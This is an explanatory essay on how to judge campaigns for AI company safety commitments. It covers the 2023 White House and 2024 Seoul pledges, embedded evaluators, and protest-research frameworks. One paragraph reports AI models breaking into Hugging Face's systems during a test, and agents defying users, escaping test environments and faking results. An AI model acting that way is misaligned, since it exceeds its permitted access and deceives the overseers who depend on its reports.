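# How to judge whether campaigns for AI safety commitments have succeeded

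## What do campaigners ask of AI companies, and what counts as a safety commitment?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, protesters, employees, researchers and governments have pressed these companies to promise safer conduct, and the companies have made many such promises. A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do or not do something to reduce harm from its models. People who agree about what a company promised can still disagree about whether the campaign for it worked.

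If a company promises to publish a safety policy, publishes one, and later rewrites it, the success of a campaign depends on whether campaigners wanted a published policy or the specific contents of the first version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes close to this case. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. In May 2024 it and fifteen other companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish such a policy. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists eight further versions of Anthropic's policy. The company still has a published policy, but it dropped a commitment to pause during these revisions.

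### Who does the asking

Protest groups make the largest demands. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants a halt to the development of frontier models. In February 2026 it joined a newer group, Pull the Plug, in a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the crowd at about 300 at its peak. According to Yeni Şafak, the marchers wanted the chief executives of the leading companies to support a pause publicly, and PauseAI's British branch brought out hundreds of people again in November. In March, Stop the AI Race, led by the activist Michael Trazzi, took a more limited demand to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported that the group wanted company leaders to commit to a conditional pause, in which each company would stop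 developing more capable models if the other leading developers also stopped.

Watchdogs mostly ask companies to do what they have already said they would. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, used a tracker to grade how well the sixteen companies that made commitments in May 2024 had followed through. The Midas Project (2025) announced the tracker shortly after the deadline for the companies to publish their policies. Four months later, The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project's *New Report from Tech Watchdogs Exposes OpenAI's Troubled History* (2025) introduced a dossier drawing on more than 200 sources, and called for OpenAI to keep the profit caps and public mission it started with.

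Employees have directed requests to both AI companies and the US government. In 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called on the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators. Quartz printed their letter in *Former OpenAI employees say AI companies pose 'serious risks'*. In July 2026 the 1,224 signers of another letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They made no request to the companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but their endorsement did not commit either company to change its own conduct. The Decoder reported that one signer, John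 Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the developers to design such mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

Outside researchers tend to ask for access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. METR responded by proposing that companies track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and study the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had by then documented 44 cases of AI agents defying their users, escaping test environments or faking results.

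Governments also broker pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quoted its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* noted that the companies choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and that the text sets no penalty for a company that does these things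 badly.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast from December 2026, Wiblin argues that companies give way to campaigners because many people inside them want to do right, and because managers fear that people who see the company as the villain will leave or never join. Wiblin, who advocates such pressure, judges its record "pretty remarkable" for the effort spent, though whether it deserves that praise depends on what one counts.

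### Five kinds of demand

Most of the demands fall into five kinds: publish a policy, test models before release, give outside evaluators access, refuse a particular use, and slow down or stop. Outsiders can check compliance with some of these much more easily than with others.

Publication is the simplest commitment to check, because anyone can see whether the document is on the company's website. Testing before release is harder to check, because a company can run a test too short to find much. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, and SecureBio reported that it got four. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to a standard that several evaluation organisations have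 adopted.

A demand to admit outside evaluators can range from asking for a visit to asking for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Much of the argument about embedded evaluators concerns who they are. Anthropic's first was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

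Some campaigners ask AI companies to refuse to serve particular customers or purposes. In 2018, Google employees petitioned management to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Because such a refusal concerns something specific, such as a contract or a customer, a breach may come to light, though secrecy around military work makes that less certain.

Campaigners make both conditional and unconditional demands to slow down or stop. The organisers of a national walkout on 20 October 2026 wanted a freeze on AI development, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters also wanted regulation from Congress. In November, four advocacy groups sued, asking a San Francisco judge to bar five companies from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced,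 Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

The usual objection to an unconditional demand is that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Fortune (2026) attributed this view to experts in July. A conditional pause answers that objection, but a developer that promises one can carry on as before as long as even one leading rival refuses to pause, and nobody could show that it had broken its promise.

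### The White House and Seoul commitments

Campaigners and watchdogs most often hold companies to the wording of two sets of pledges, signed in 2023 and 2024. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards*, 2023). The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories in September.

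The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies agreed to red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find dangerous abilities and flaws), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Outsiders can check some of these commitments, such as whether a company has published a report on a significant new model. But the companies promised only to "work toward" information sharing, and an AI company would want to build AI that helps with problems like cancer anyway.

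Two further clauses matter for judging success. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else on the market in mid-2023. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments included very little on enforcement. Fortune (2023) observed that some of them called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

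The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, covered fewer topics in more depth. The signers included the large American developers, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Mistral AI of France and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Under the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation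 can keep its risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, particularly welcomed the commitment to halt models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.

Each company decides for itself how to apply that sentence. It sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government and others "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go on. The signers may also change their approaches, provided that they publish the changes and give reasons. A company therefore doesn't break its Seoul promise just by rewriting its policy; whether it has broken the promise depends on what it removed.

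The documents that the Seoul signers promised are called frontier safety policies. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's was the first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By then, twenty companies had signed up to the Seoul commitments, sixteen at Seoul and four later.

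In a typical policy, the developer names capabilities that would pose severe risk, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It says how and when it will test for these capabilities, and lists the security measures and safeguards it will put in place if a model comes close to having them. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. The policies of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI had none, although all four companies had signed the Seoul commitment not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds.

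### From a remark to a legal duty

Promises also differ in form. A promise may be only an executive's remark, or it may be a signed pledge, a company policy, a contract with an outside party, or a legal duty. The demand for embedded evaluators took several of these forms within ten weeks in 2026, and its content changed between them.

After Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". The White House accord followed on 29 September, with a looser commitment to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

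These agreements are the most definite of the three promises, but in important respects they give less than Altman's remark did. Apollo, for instance, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without its prior approval, and none of the four organisations can read the internal messaging system, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, pointed out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling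 the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. On that reading, OpenAI kept its signed promise but did not fully meet the pledge Altman had made in speech.

Contracts can also conflict with public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to approve new evaluators' reports.

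A company policy falls between a pledge and a contract. It is usually more detailed than a pledge, but the company can rewrite it. Only a legal duty removes that power, and perhaps only in part. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developers still write the framework themselves.

### Four stages of success

The same campaign can look like a success or a failure depending on what you look at and when, so it helps to separate four stages.

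1. Promise won: the company publicly commits to what the campaign asked for, or to part of it.
2. Promise kept: the company does what it said, by the date it gave.
3. Change lasting: the new conduct continues after the pressure has eased, and when continuing is costly.
4. Risk reduced: harm is less likely, or less severe, than it would have been without the campaign.

A company gets much of the credit for a promise on the day it signs but bears most of the burden later, which is one reason campaigners may win a promise that the company doesn't keep. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Outsiders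 often cannot find out even this much. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, complained in a 2024 thread that the public had "no good way" to tell whether companies were sticking to their voluntary commitments, as quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger*.

A developer can keep a promise and later undo it. It might publish its policy on time, then remove the burdensome parts two years later. It would still have met the deadline, and the campaigners who secured that deadline may have moved on by then.

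Lasting change does not necessarily make anyone safer. OpenAI could give SecureBio four days with every model for the next decade, and the testing could still find little. Thresholds may be so high that models do damage before reaching them. Or a developer may stop a dangerous line of work and a competitor may take it up, which is called displacement.

The stages also don't always come in order. In February and March 2026, months before Altman's remark and the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Anyone counting only promises would have missed this assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says it involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations.

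## How have scholars of protest defined success?

Sociologists have long had trouble deciding when a protest has succeeded. In August 1963 at least 200,000 people marched on Washington to press for a civil rights bill, and the following July Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. *How Social Movements Matter* (Giugni, McAdam and Tilly, 1999) treats the Act as a fundamental step, but only one step, towards the broader goal of freedom and equality in everyday life. The movement could be called a success in 1964 on the basis of the law alone, but judging it by how Americans actually treated one another would have taken longer.

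The choice of measure can determine whether a study finds that protest had any influence. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, compares two studies of how civil rights protest affected American legislation on equal employment opportunity. Paul Burstein counted the sponsors of such bills and found no influence, while Wayne Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence. Research on AI commitments could produce a similar disagreement if one scholar counted the companies that signed at Seoul and another scored what their policies contain.

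### Gamson's 53 groups

The American sociologist William Gamson made the first systematic attempt to measure the success of protest groups, in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He wanted to test the pluralist view that American politics was open to any group willing to organise and behave moderately. He took a random sample of 53 "challenging groups" active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and asked two things about each.

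Gamson first asked whether the group's opponents had come to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. He called this acceptance and looked for four signs of it: the opponent consulted the group, negotiated with it, formally recognised it, or brought its members into the opponent's organisation. He then asked whether the people the group claimed to speak for had gained new advantages during the challenge or in its aftermath.

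Gamson distinguished four outcomes, based on whether a group won acceptance from its opponent and whether it won new advantages. He called winning both "full response" and winning neither "collapse." In "preemption," the opponent granted the advantages but never accepted the group. In "co-optation," it accepted the group but granted no advantages. An AI company that tightens its testing rules after a protest but refuses to meet the protesters has preempted them. If it gives its critics seats on an advisory council and carries on as before, it has co-opted them.

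*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that 26 of the 53 groups (49 per cent) passed the test of new advantages, meaning that they achieved most or all of the advantages they sought. Gamson also looked for what the successful groups had in common, and *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) lists his main results. Groups did better if they had a single demand rather than several, and if they offered "selective incentives", which are rewards that only participants receive. Successful groups tended to be centralised and bureaucratic and to avoid internal splits. Groups that used violence or other disruptive tactics succeeded more often, while those that suffered violence succeeded less often.

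Gamson printed his data in the book, and several researchers reanalysed it. Most of them supported at least part of his account, but Jack Goldstone found in 1980 that organisation and tactics had no effect on whether a group succeeded, and argued that broad national crises mattered much more. Other critics noted that one group's success might depend on the fate of another in the sample, and that Gamson had not separated objective success from perceived success. His study is therefore a poor guide to tactics for anyone campaigning against an AI company, but most later definitions of success start from its two measures.

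Most of the reanalyses have upheld the finding that groups that set out to replace or destroy their opponents usually failed. Steedly and Foley (1979) confirmed it with more advanced statistics, and also found that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups fighting alone. Fuller gives the example of the labour movement, in which unions that wanted concessions from employers had some success, while early groups that wanted workers to take over the companies had none. A demand that an AI company stop building frontier models threatens its main business, even if it is not quite a demand to replace the company, so this evidence suggests it would fail more often than a demand for better testing. However, part of the pattern may come from the way Gamson measured success, since a group that asked for little could win "most or all" of what it sought through small concessions.

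### Schumaker's ladder

Gamson's test of new advantages doesn't distinguish a law on paper from a real improvement in people's lives. In 1975 the political scientist Paul Schumaker separated the two by defining five levels of government response to protesters, from hearing them out to solving their problem. Burstein, Rachel Einwohner and Jocelyn Hollander added a sixth in 1995, for changes in the political system itself. Schumaker wrote about governments, but each level has a rough equivalent in how an AI company behaves.

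| Level | What a government does | What an AI company does |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Hears the protesters | Meets campaigners or answers their letter |
| Agenda | Puts the demand up for decision | Has its executives or board consider the demand |
| Policy | Passes a law that meets the demand | Publishes a commitment or a safety policy |
| Output | Carries out and enforces the law | Runs the tests, admits the evaluators or refuses the contract |
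| Impact | Relieves the grievance behind the protest | Makes harm from its models less likely or less severe |
| Structural | Changes institutions so that the protesters have more influence in future | Gives staff or outsiders a standing say that management cannot remove by itself |

Herbert Kitschelt's coarser typology, from a 1986 comparison of antinuclear movements in four Western democracies, distinguishes procedural, substantive and structural effects. *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (Giugni 2008) matches procedural effects to Gamson's "acceptance" and substantive effects to his "new advantages". Structural effects change the conditions in which a movement acts, for example by bringing down a government. The closest equivalent in an AI company would be a change in who controls it. The two watchdogs behind the 2025 dossier on OpenAI made a structural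 demand when they called on the company to keep its profit caps and its public mission.

Schumaker's levels are more useful than Kitschelt's for judging AI commitments, because most of the disputes are about whether a policy led to the promised output or whether that output had the intended impact. SecureBio got four of its promised five days with OpenAI's model, so in that case the campaign for outside testing succeeded on policy and mostly succeeded on output, but its impact is still an open question.

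Even so, researchers have concentrated on policy. Giugni (1998) suggests in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that this is partly because they believe policy changes are easier to measure than cultural ones. People who follow AI companies are similarly tempted to concentrate on published policies.

There is a case for counting access as success. Thomas Rochon and Daniel Mazmanian argued in 1993 that groups win substantive gains more easily once they have some acceptance, so a meeting with a company's safety team may be worth having even if it produces nothing that month. But a company can also use meetings to co-opt campaigners, who have less reason to call the meetings progress if a year of them has changed nothing in what the company publishes or does.

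A campaign may also need different methods for different levels of success. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, contrasts research on two American movements. Disruption by poor people's movements helped get an issue onto the agenda, while research on the women's movement suggested that negotiation and persuasion inside institutions were better suited to getting policies passed and carried out. A march past OpenAI's offices that leads to no new policy may still have succeeded in getting the subject discussed.

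None of the six levels measures whether a gain lasts. A government or a company can reach the level of output and later return to a lower one. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made such reversals central to their work on welfare in the United States, arguing that the authorities expand relief to quiet disorder and usually withdraw the concessions once it subsides. Later researchers tested the argument on the relief programmes of the 1930s and the urban riots of the 1960s, and Giugni found no clear-cut answer in their results. Even if Piven and Cloward were wrong about welfare, a campaign can fail in the way they described, and a single observation made soon after the protest would miss it.

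### Stated aims, shared benefits and side effects

The most natural test is whether campaigners got what they asked for. Its advantage is that campaigners stated their demand publicly beforehand, so nobody can quietly change it to fit the result. Its weakness is that demands vary so much in size. By this test, a group that asks an AI company to publish a policy, and gets a vague one, has fully succeeded. PauseAI will have failed if it does not get the halt it demands, even if it helps bring about large improvements in security and testing.

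It is also often unclear whose aims should count. In the 1998 review, Giugni objects that people who speak of a movement's success treat it as a single actor, although leaders and members often disagree about the goal even within one organisation. The campaigns around AI companies have similar disagreements. A conditional pause would please some of the people who marched in 2026, but others would see it as a trick. Participants may also judge a result differently from outsiders, and they have reasons to exaggerate because claiming victories makes it easier to recruit. Suh quotes David Meyer's warning that there is "no automatic relationship" between what movements achieve and what they claim or get credit for.

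One remedy is to score each demand separately and allow for partial success. Edwin Amenta and two colleagues did something like this in 1992 by distinguishing three levels of success, with degrees within each. Scoring this way handles disagreement among campaigners reasonably well, because readers can see which demands were met and decide how much each one matters. It still leaves out benefits that nobody demanded.

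For those, Amenta and Michael Young proposed the collective-goods criterion in 1999. A collective good is a benefit that everyone in a group shares, whether or not they worked for it. By this criterion, a campaign succeeds to the extent that it wins such goods for the people it claims to represent, even if they differ from what it asked for. Amenta's main case is the Townsend Movement, which campaigned in the 1930s for a pension plan for old people. Congress never passed the plan, so the movement failed by its stated aims. But in 1935 the Roosevelt government enacted the Social Security Act, which left old people in America better off. Suh, following Amenta, describes the Act as a collective benefit that came in response to the cause the movement had taken up.

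A group can also win exactly what it asked for, and gain members and standing from the victory, while the people it speaks for gain nothing. For example, an evaluation organisation that campaigns for access to AI companies might secure that access and gain a reputation without finding anything that makes the public safer. Its campaign would count as a success under the stated-aims test but not under the collective-goods criterion.

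I see two difficulties in applying it to AI, though neither is fatal.

Economists can measure pensions in dollars, but nobody can measure a fall in the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened, so people who disagree about the risk will disagree about the benefit. The criterion is also generous, because a campaign could claim credit for any improvement that happens while it is active, unless it has to show that the improvement would not have happened otherwise. An observer who judges a campaign by its stated aims at least knows which changes to look for.

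Giugni's other objection, in the 1998 review, is that the effects of protest are often indirect or unintended, and sometimes contrary to what the protesters wanted. Protest can provoke repression, for instance, or an opposing movement. Winning can also weaken a movement, as when the American women's movement declined after it secured the vote in 1920. Suh also cites the argument that Western women's movements won many laws and policies on gender, and that these victories weakened their ability to attack the deeper causes of inequality, which is called "failure through success".

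An AI campaign could go wrong in similar ways. If watchdogs publicly shame every company that misses a precise target, companies may meet their targets, or they may write policies without precise targets. In the second case, the watchdogs would record fewer broken promises each year even as the promises became worth less.

Giugni offers a partial reply to this objection. He reserves "outcomes" for effects that bear on a movement's goals, and uses "consequences" for everything that follows from its actions. An observer can then say that a campaign succeeded because it achieved its goal, and that it also did harm. This keeps the word "success" usable, but a successful campaign is then not necessarily one people should be glad of.

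### When the target is a company

Most of this research concerns governments, and Kolb explicitly excludes strikes and boycotts against corporations. But Gamson's sample contained so many trade unions that critics complained, and Giugni opens his 1998 review with a campaign against the oil company Shell. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, many drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, particularly in Germany, and the company gave up the plan within a few weeks. Giugni calls this a significant victory but adds that a third party, such as a politician, may have contributed.

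Shell could give way that quickly because it needed no vote in a legislature. An AI company's managers can withdraw a safety policy just as quickly, and the Seoul commitments do not forbid replacing one overnight. A government usually has to pass a new law to undo an old one, in public and against whatever opposition remains. A company's policy is therefore weaker evidence of success than a state's, and structural changes matter more, since they can limit what managers can undo.

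An AI company also does not have to reply to people who are not its shareholders, customers or staff, so someone on hunger strike outside its offices may never hear from it. Elected politicians, by contrast, need votes, and courts have to deal with the claims that people bring before them. This makes the lower levels of Schumaker's ladder hard to assess for companies. Executives may ignore a protest in public but argue about it for weeks in private, or they may receive the protesters politely and never mention the subject again. Outsiders who saw only the public silence or the polite meeting would misjudge how seriously the company had taken the protest.

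Rivals can help a campaign win a concession from a company, but they can also make that concession less effective. They helped Greenpeace because drivers who were angry with Shell could fill up elsewhere. An AI company's customers and researchers can also leave. But Greenpeace wanted Shell to abandon its plan for a single installation, which no competitor was going to take over. If an AI company gives up a dangerous line of research, a rival is much more likely to take it up. The company's promise binds only itself, unlike a law, which binds every company under the government's authority. A concession can therefore be a complete success at the level of output and achieve almost nothing at the level of impact.

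### Decoupling

A company can also keep its formal policy but ignore it in everyday practice, which sociologists call decoupling. The idea comes from a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who wanted to explain why organisations in the same field have such similar formal structures. They argued that organisations adopt the structures that outsiders regard as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and support, whether or not the structures help with the work. Where the official rules get in the way of the work, an organisation can keep the rules on paper and work differently in practice. It then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap.

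Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The people who write a safety policy may believe every word of it, while the people who train and release models work to a schedule that leaves no time to follow it. Decoupling differs from a reversal because the policy stays on the website, and it need not involve a clear breach. If a policy commits the company to "consider" its test results, the company can consider them every time and still release the model.

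A weak promise is easy to mistake for decoupling, which is a gap between a document and what people in the company do. Finding decoupling takes evidence from inside the company: who has the authority to delay a release, whether the safety team gets its results before or after the decision, and whether a bad result has ever changed the date. The four companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published policies with no conditions for halting development left a gap between two documents, which an outsider can find by reading them.

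## When does a company's response count as a concession?

A concession is anything a company grants, in words or deeds, that moves towards what campaigners asked for. Concessions vary widely in size, from a sympathetic remark in an interview to a contract with penalties. On the day a company makes a promise, an observer can judge how much it has agreed to, but can't check for decoupling until the company has had a chance to keep or ignore the promise.

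### Six tests for a new promise

A company's promise counts as a concession only if it meets at least part of the campaign's demand. If campaigners ask for outside testing and the company announces a research fund instead, that is not a concession, even if the fund does some good.

When the promise does match, its worth depends on five other things: whether it names a specific action, whether it sets a deadline, how much the company must do or give up beyond what it would have done anyway, which conditions would release the company from the promise, and how an outsider could check that it was kept. The table applies all six tests to a vague pledge from the White House commitments of 2023 and a precise one from Seoul in 2024.

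| Test | "Work toward" sharing information about risks (2023) | Publish a safety framework (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the demand | Right subject, but only a promise of effort | Full, for anyone who wanted published policies |
| Specific action | None | Publish a document that sets risk thresholds |
| Deadline | None | The next summit, in February 2025 |
| Cost to the company | Close to nothing | Low |
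| Conditions | Lapses once regulation covers the same ground | None on publishing, though the company may revise the document later |
| Means of checking | None | Anyone can look for the document |

The Seoul pledge to write a framework does well on everything except how much it requires companies to give up. Writing a framework takes staff time, and a company that chooses its own thresholds can set them where they won't interfere with its plans. The other promise at Seoul, not to develop a model at all if its risks stayed above the thresholds, was the more demanding one.

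A response's high cost is evidence that a company has changed course, but it doesn't measure how much anyone else benefits. A developer might fix a serious security flaw for very little money, and the fix would still be worth having.

Conditions need close reading because they can contain escape clauses, which let a company set its promise aside in stated circumstances. Two of the policies that companies published for the February 2025 deadline had such clauses. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised to protect its models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google at least justified its condition by saying that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company uses them. Outsiders can also check Google's condition by looking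 at what its rivals have adopted, whereas only Meta can decide what is commercially practicable for it.

Sometimes campaigners can't name a specific action because nobody yet knows the right one. Tyler Johnston, who worked on corporate campaigns at the animal-welfare group The Humane League and later founded The Midas Project, suggested a solution in 2023. Animal-welfare groups that didn't know which chicken breeds were best had asked companies to use whichever breeds a named certifier approved once it finished its research. An AI company could similarly promise to test every new frontier model in ways a trusted outside body had approved, and to publish the results. Johnston thought no such body existed for AI at the time.

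### Johnston's rule

Johnston also proposed that a company concedes when it expects resisting the campaign to hurt it at least as much as conceding would. Johnston based this rule on experience rather than statistics, and accepted that people in companies also act for other reasons, including wanting to do the right thing.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A campaign would cost an AI company $5 million in lost customers, departing staff and managers' time. Publishing a safety policy would cost it $1 million, giving outside evaluators three weeks with each model would cost $4 million, and delaying its next model by three months would cost $300 million. Under Johnston's rule, the company publishes the policy or admits the evaluators if campaigners ask, but refuses the delay. Campaigners would have to make refusal sixty times as expensive to win the delay.

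If the company could end the same campaign by promising to "explore" outside evaluation, at a cost of $100,000, it would have no financial reason to offer the three weeks. If companies behave this way, the promises that campaigners win most easily may be the ones that change least. Johnston noticed something similar in the food industry, where businesses readily said they would strive for happy and healthy animals but were much more reluctant to sign up to a certified standard.

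A commitment that was easy to win can still be meaningful, since some companies may never have considered the change before somebody asked. Jamie Harris, a researcher on social movements, recalled that The Humane League's British branch won about 50 commitments in its first year with one staff member, mostly by asking for things nobody had asked for before. Harris had not been able to verify the figure.

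Johnston's larger worry was that the rule might make AI campaigns hopeless. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can calculate the increase in advance. An AI company that slows down might lose its place in a very valuable market, and Johnston was not sure this cost had a limit. Google had more than 90 per cent of the web search market, yet it went into a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If leading in AI is worth as much as the companies believe, a campaign would have to threaten them with huge losses before they accepted any safeguard that slowed them down.

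Harris, whose proposal for corporate campaigns on AI had prompted Johnston's comments, replied that the race between AI companies could also help campaigners. If falling behind by a few months is disastrous for a company, then anything that might delay it that long is a powerful threat. This argument made Johnston much less certain that campaigns could not put enough pressure on companies.

The reply helps only campaigners who can cause a delay. A march outside an office delays nobody, but researchers can slow a company down by leaving or by turning down a job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He claimed that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested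 in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in making this claim. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, added that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would give rival companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

### What moved companies facing boycotts

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), by the sociologist Brayden King, provides more systematic evidence about when companies give in. King collected newspaper reports of boycotts of American corporations between 1990 and 2005 and asked why some targets conceded and others didn't. He expected boycotts to work by threatening a company's resources, including its reputation, mainly through media coverage. He concluded that boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention,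 especially if the company's reputation had already come under attack and its sales were falling.

King found his cases in newspapers, so his sample leaves out boycotts without press coverage, which probably failed more often. The share of companies that conceded is therefore likely to be higher in his sample than in campaigns generally. His finding about what made success more likely is more useful for AI, but only partly encouraging. The leading developers attract plenty of coverage, and several have had their reputations attacked, but their sales have been growing fast.

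King also found that a target's share price fell by nearly 1 per cent for each day of national print coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). For a company worth $100 billion, that would be almost $1 billion a day, far more than most campaigns could cost it in lost sales. Even so, the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research quoted King in 2017 suggesting that companies might do better to "wait it out", because so many boycotts were competing for attention that the public couldn't follow any one for long.

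Companies can also respond to criticism without conceding. *Keeping Up Appearances*, by Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King, studied boycotts from the same years and found that companies responded with more "prosocial" activity, meaning announcements of good works. An AI company that responds to a protest about testing by funding a university centre is doing the same thing. Counting every friendly response as a concession would make campaigns look far more effective than they are.

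### Cheap talk and tied hands

What a company gives up to make a promise also helps show whether the company will keep it. In the theory of credible commitment, which economists and political scientists developed to study bargaining, a statement is "cheap talk" if a company could make it without giving anything up, whether or not it meant it. Such a statement is very little evidence of the company's intentions. A "costly signal" is an action that would be worthwhile only for a company that means what it says.

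In the 1990s, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways governments make threats believable. A government can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a threat in front of voters. An AI company sinks costs if it spends heavily on a safety team before anyone can hold it to its promise. It ties its hands if it signs a contract with penalties or gives an outside evaluator the right to publish whatever it finds.

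Tying hands has an advantage for campaigners because it changes what the company will want to do later. Money already spent on a safety team doesn't make it any cheaper to delay a release next year. But even a large penalty may not deter a company from breaking a promise if outsiders are unlikely to find out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breaking a promise would save a company $50 million and the penalty is $60 million. If the breach would certainly be discovered, the company does better to keep its word. If outsiders have only an even chance of discovering it, the expected penalty falls to $30 million and the company does better to break its word. The penalty would then have to exceed $100 million to deter the company.

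A public promise constrains a company somewhat even without a contract, because a company that breaks one may lose staff, customers or political goodwill. It loses more when it has clearly broken the promise, which is harder to establish if the promise was vague.

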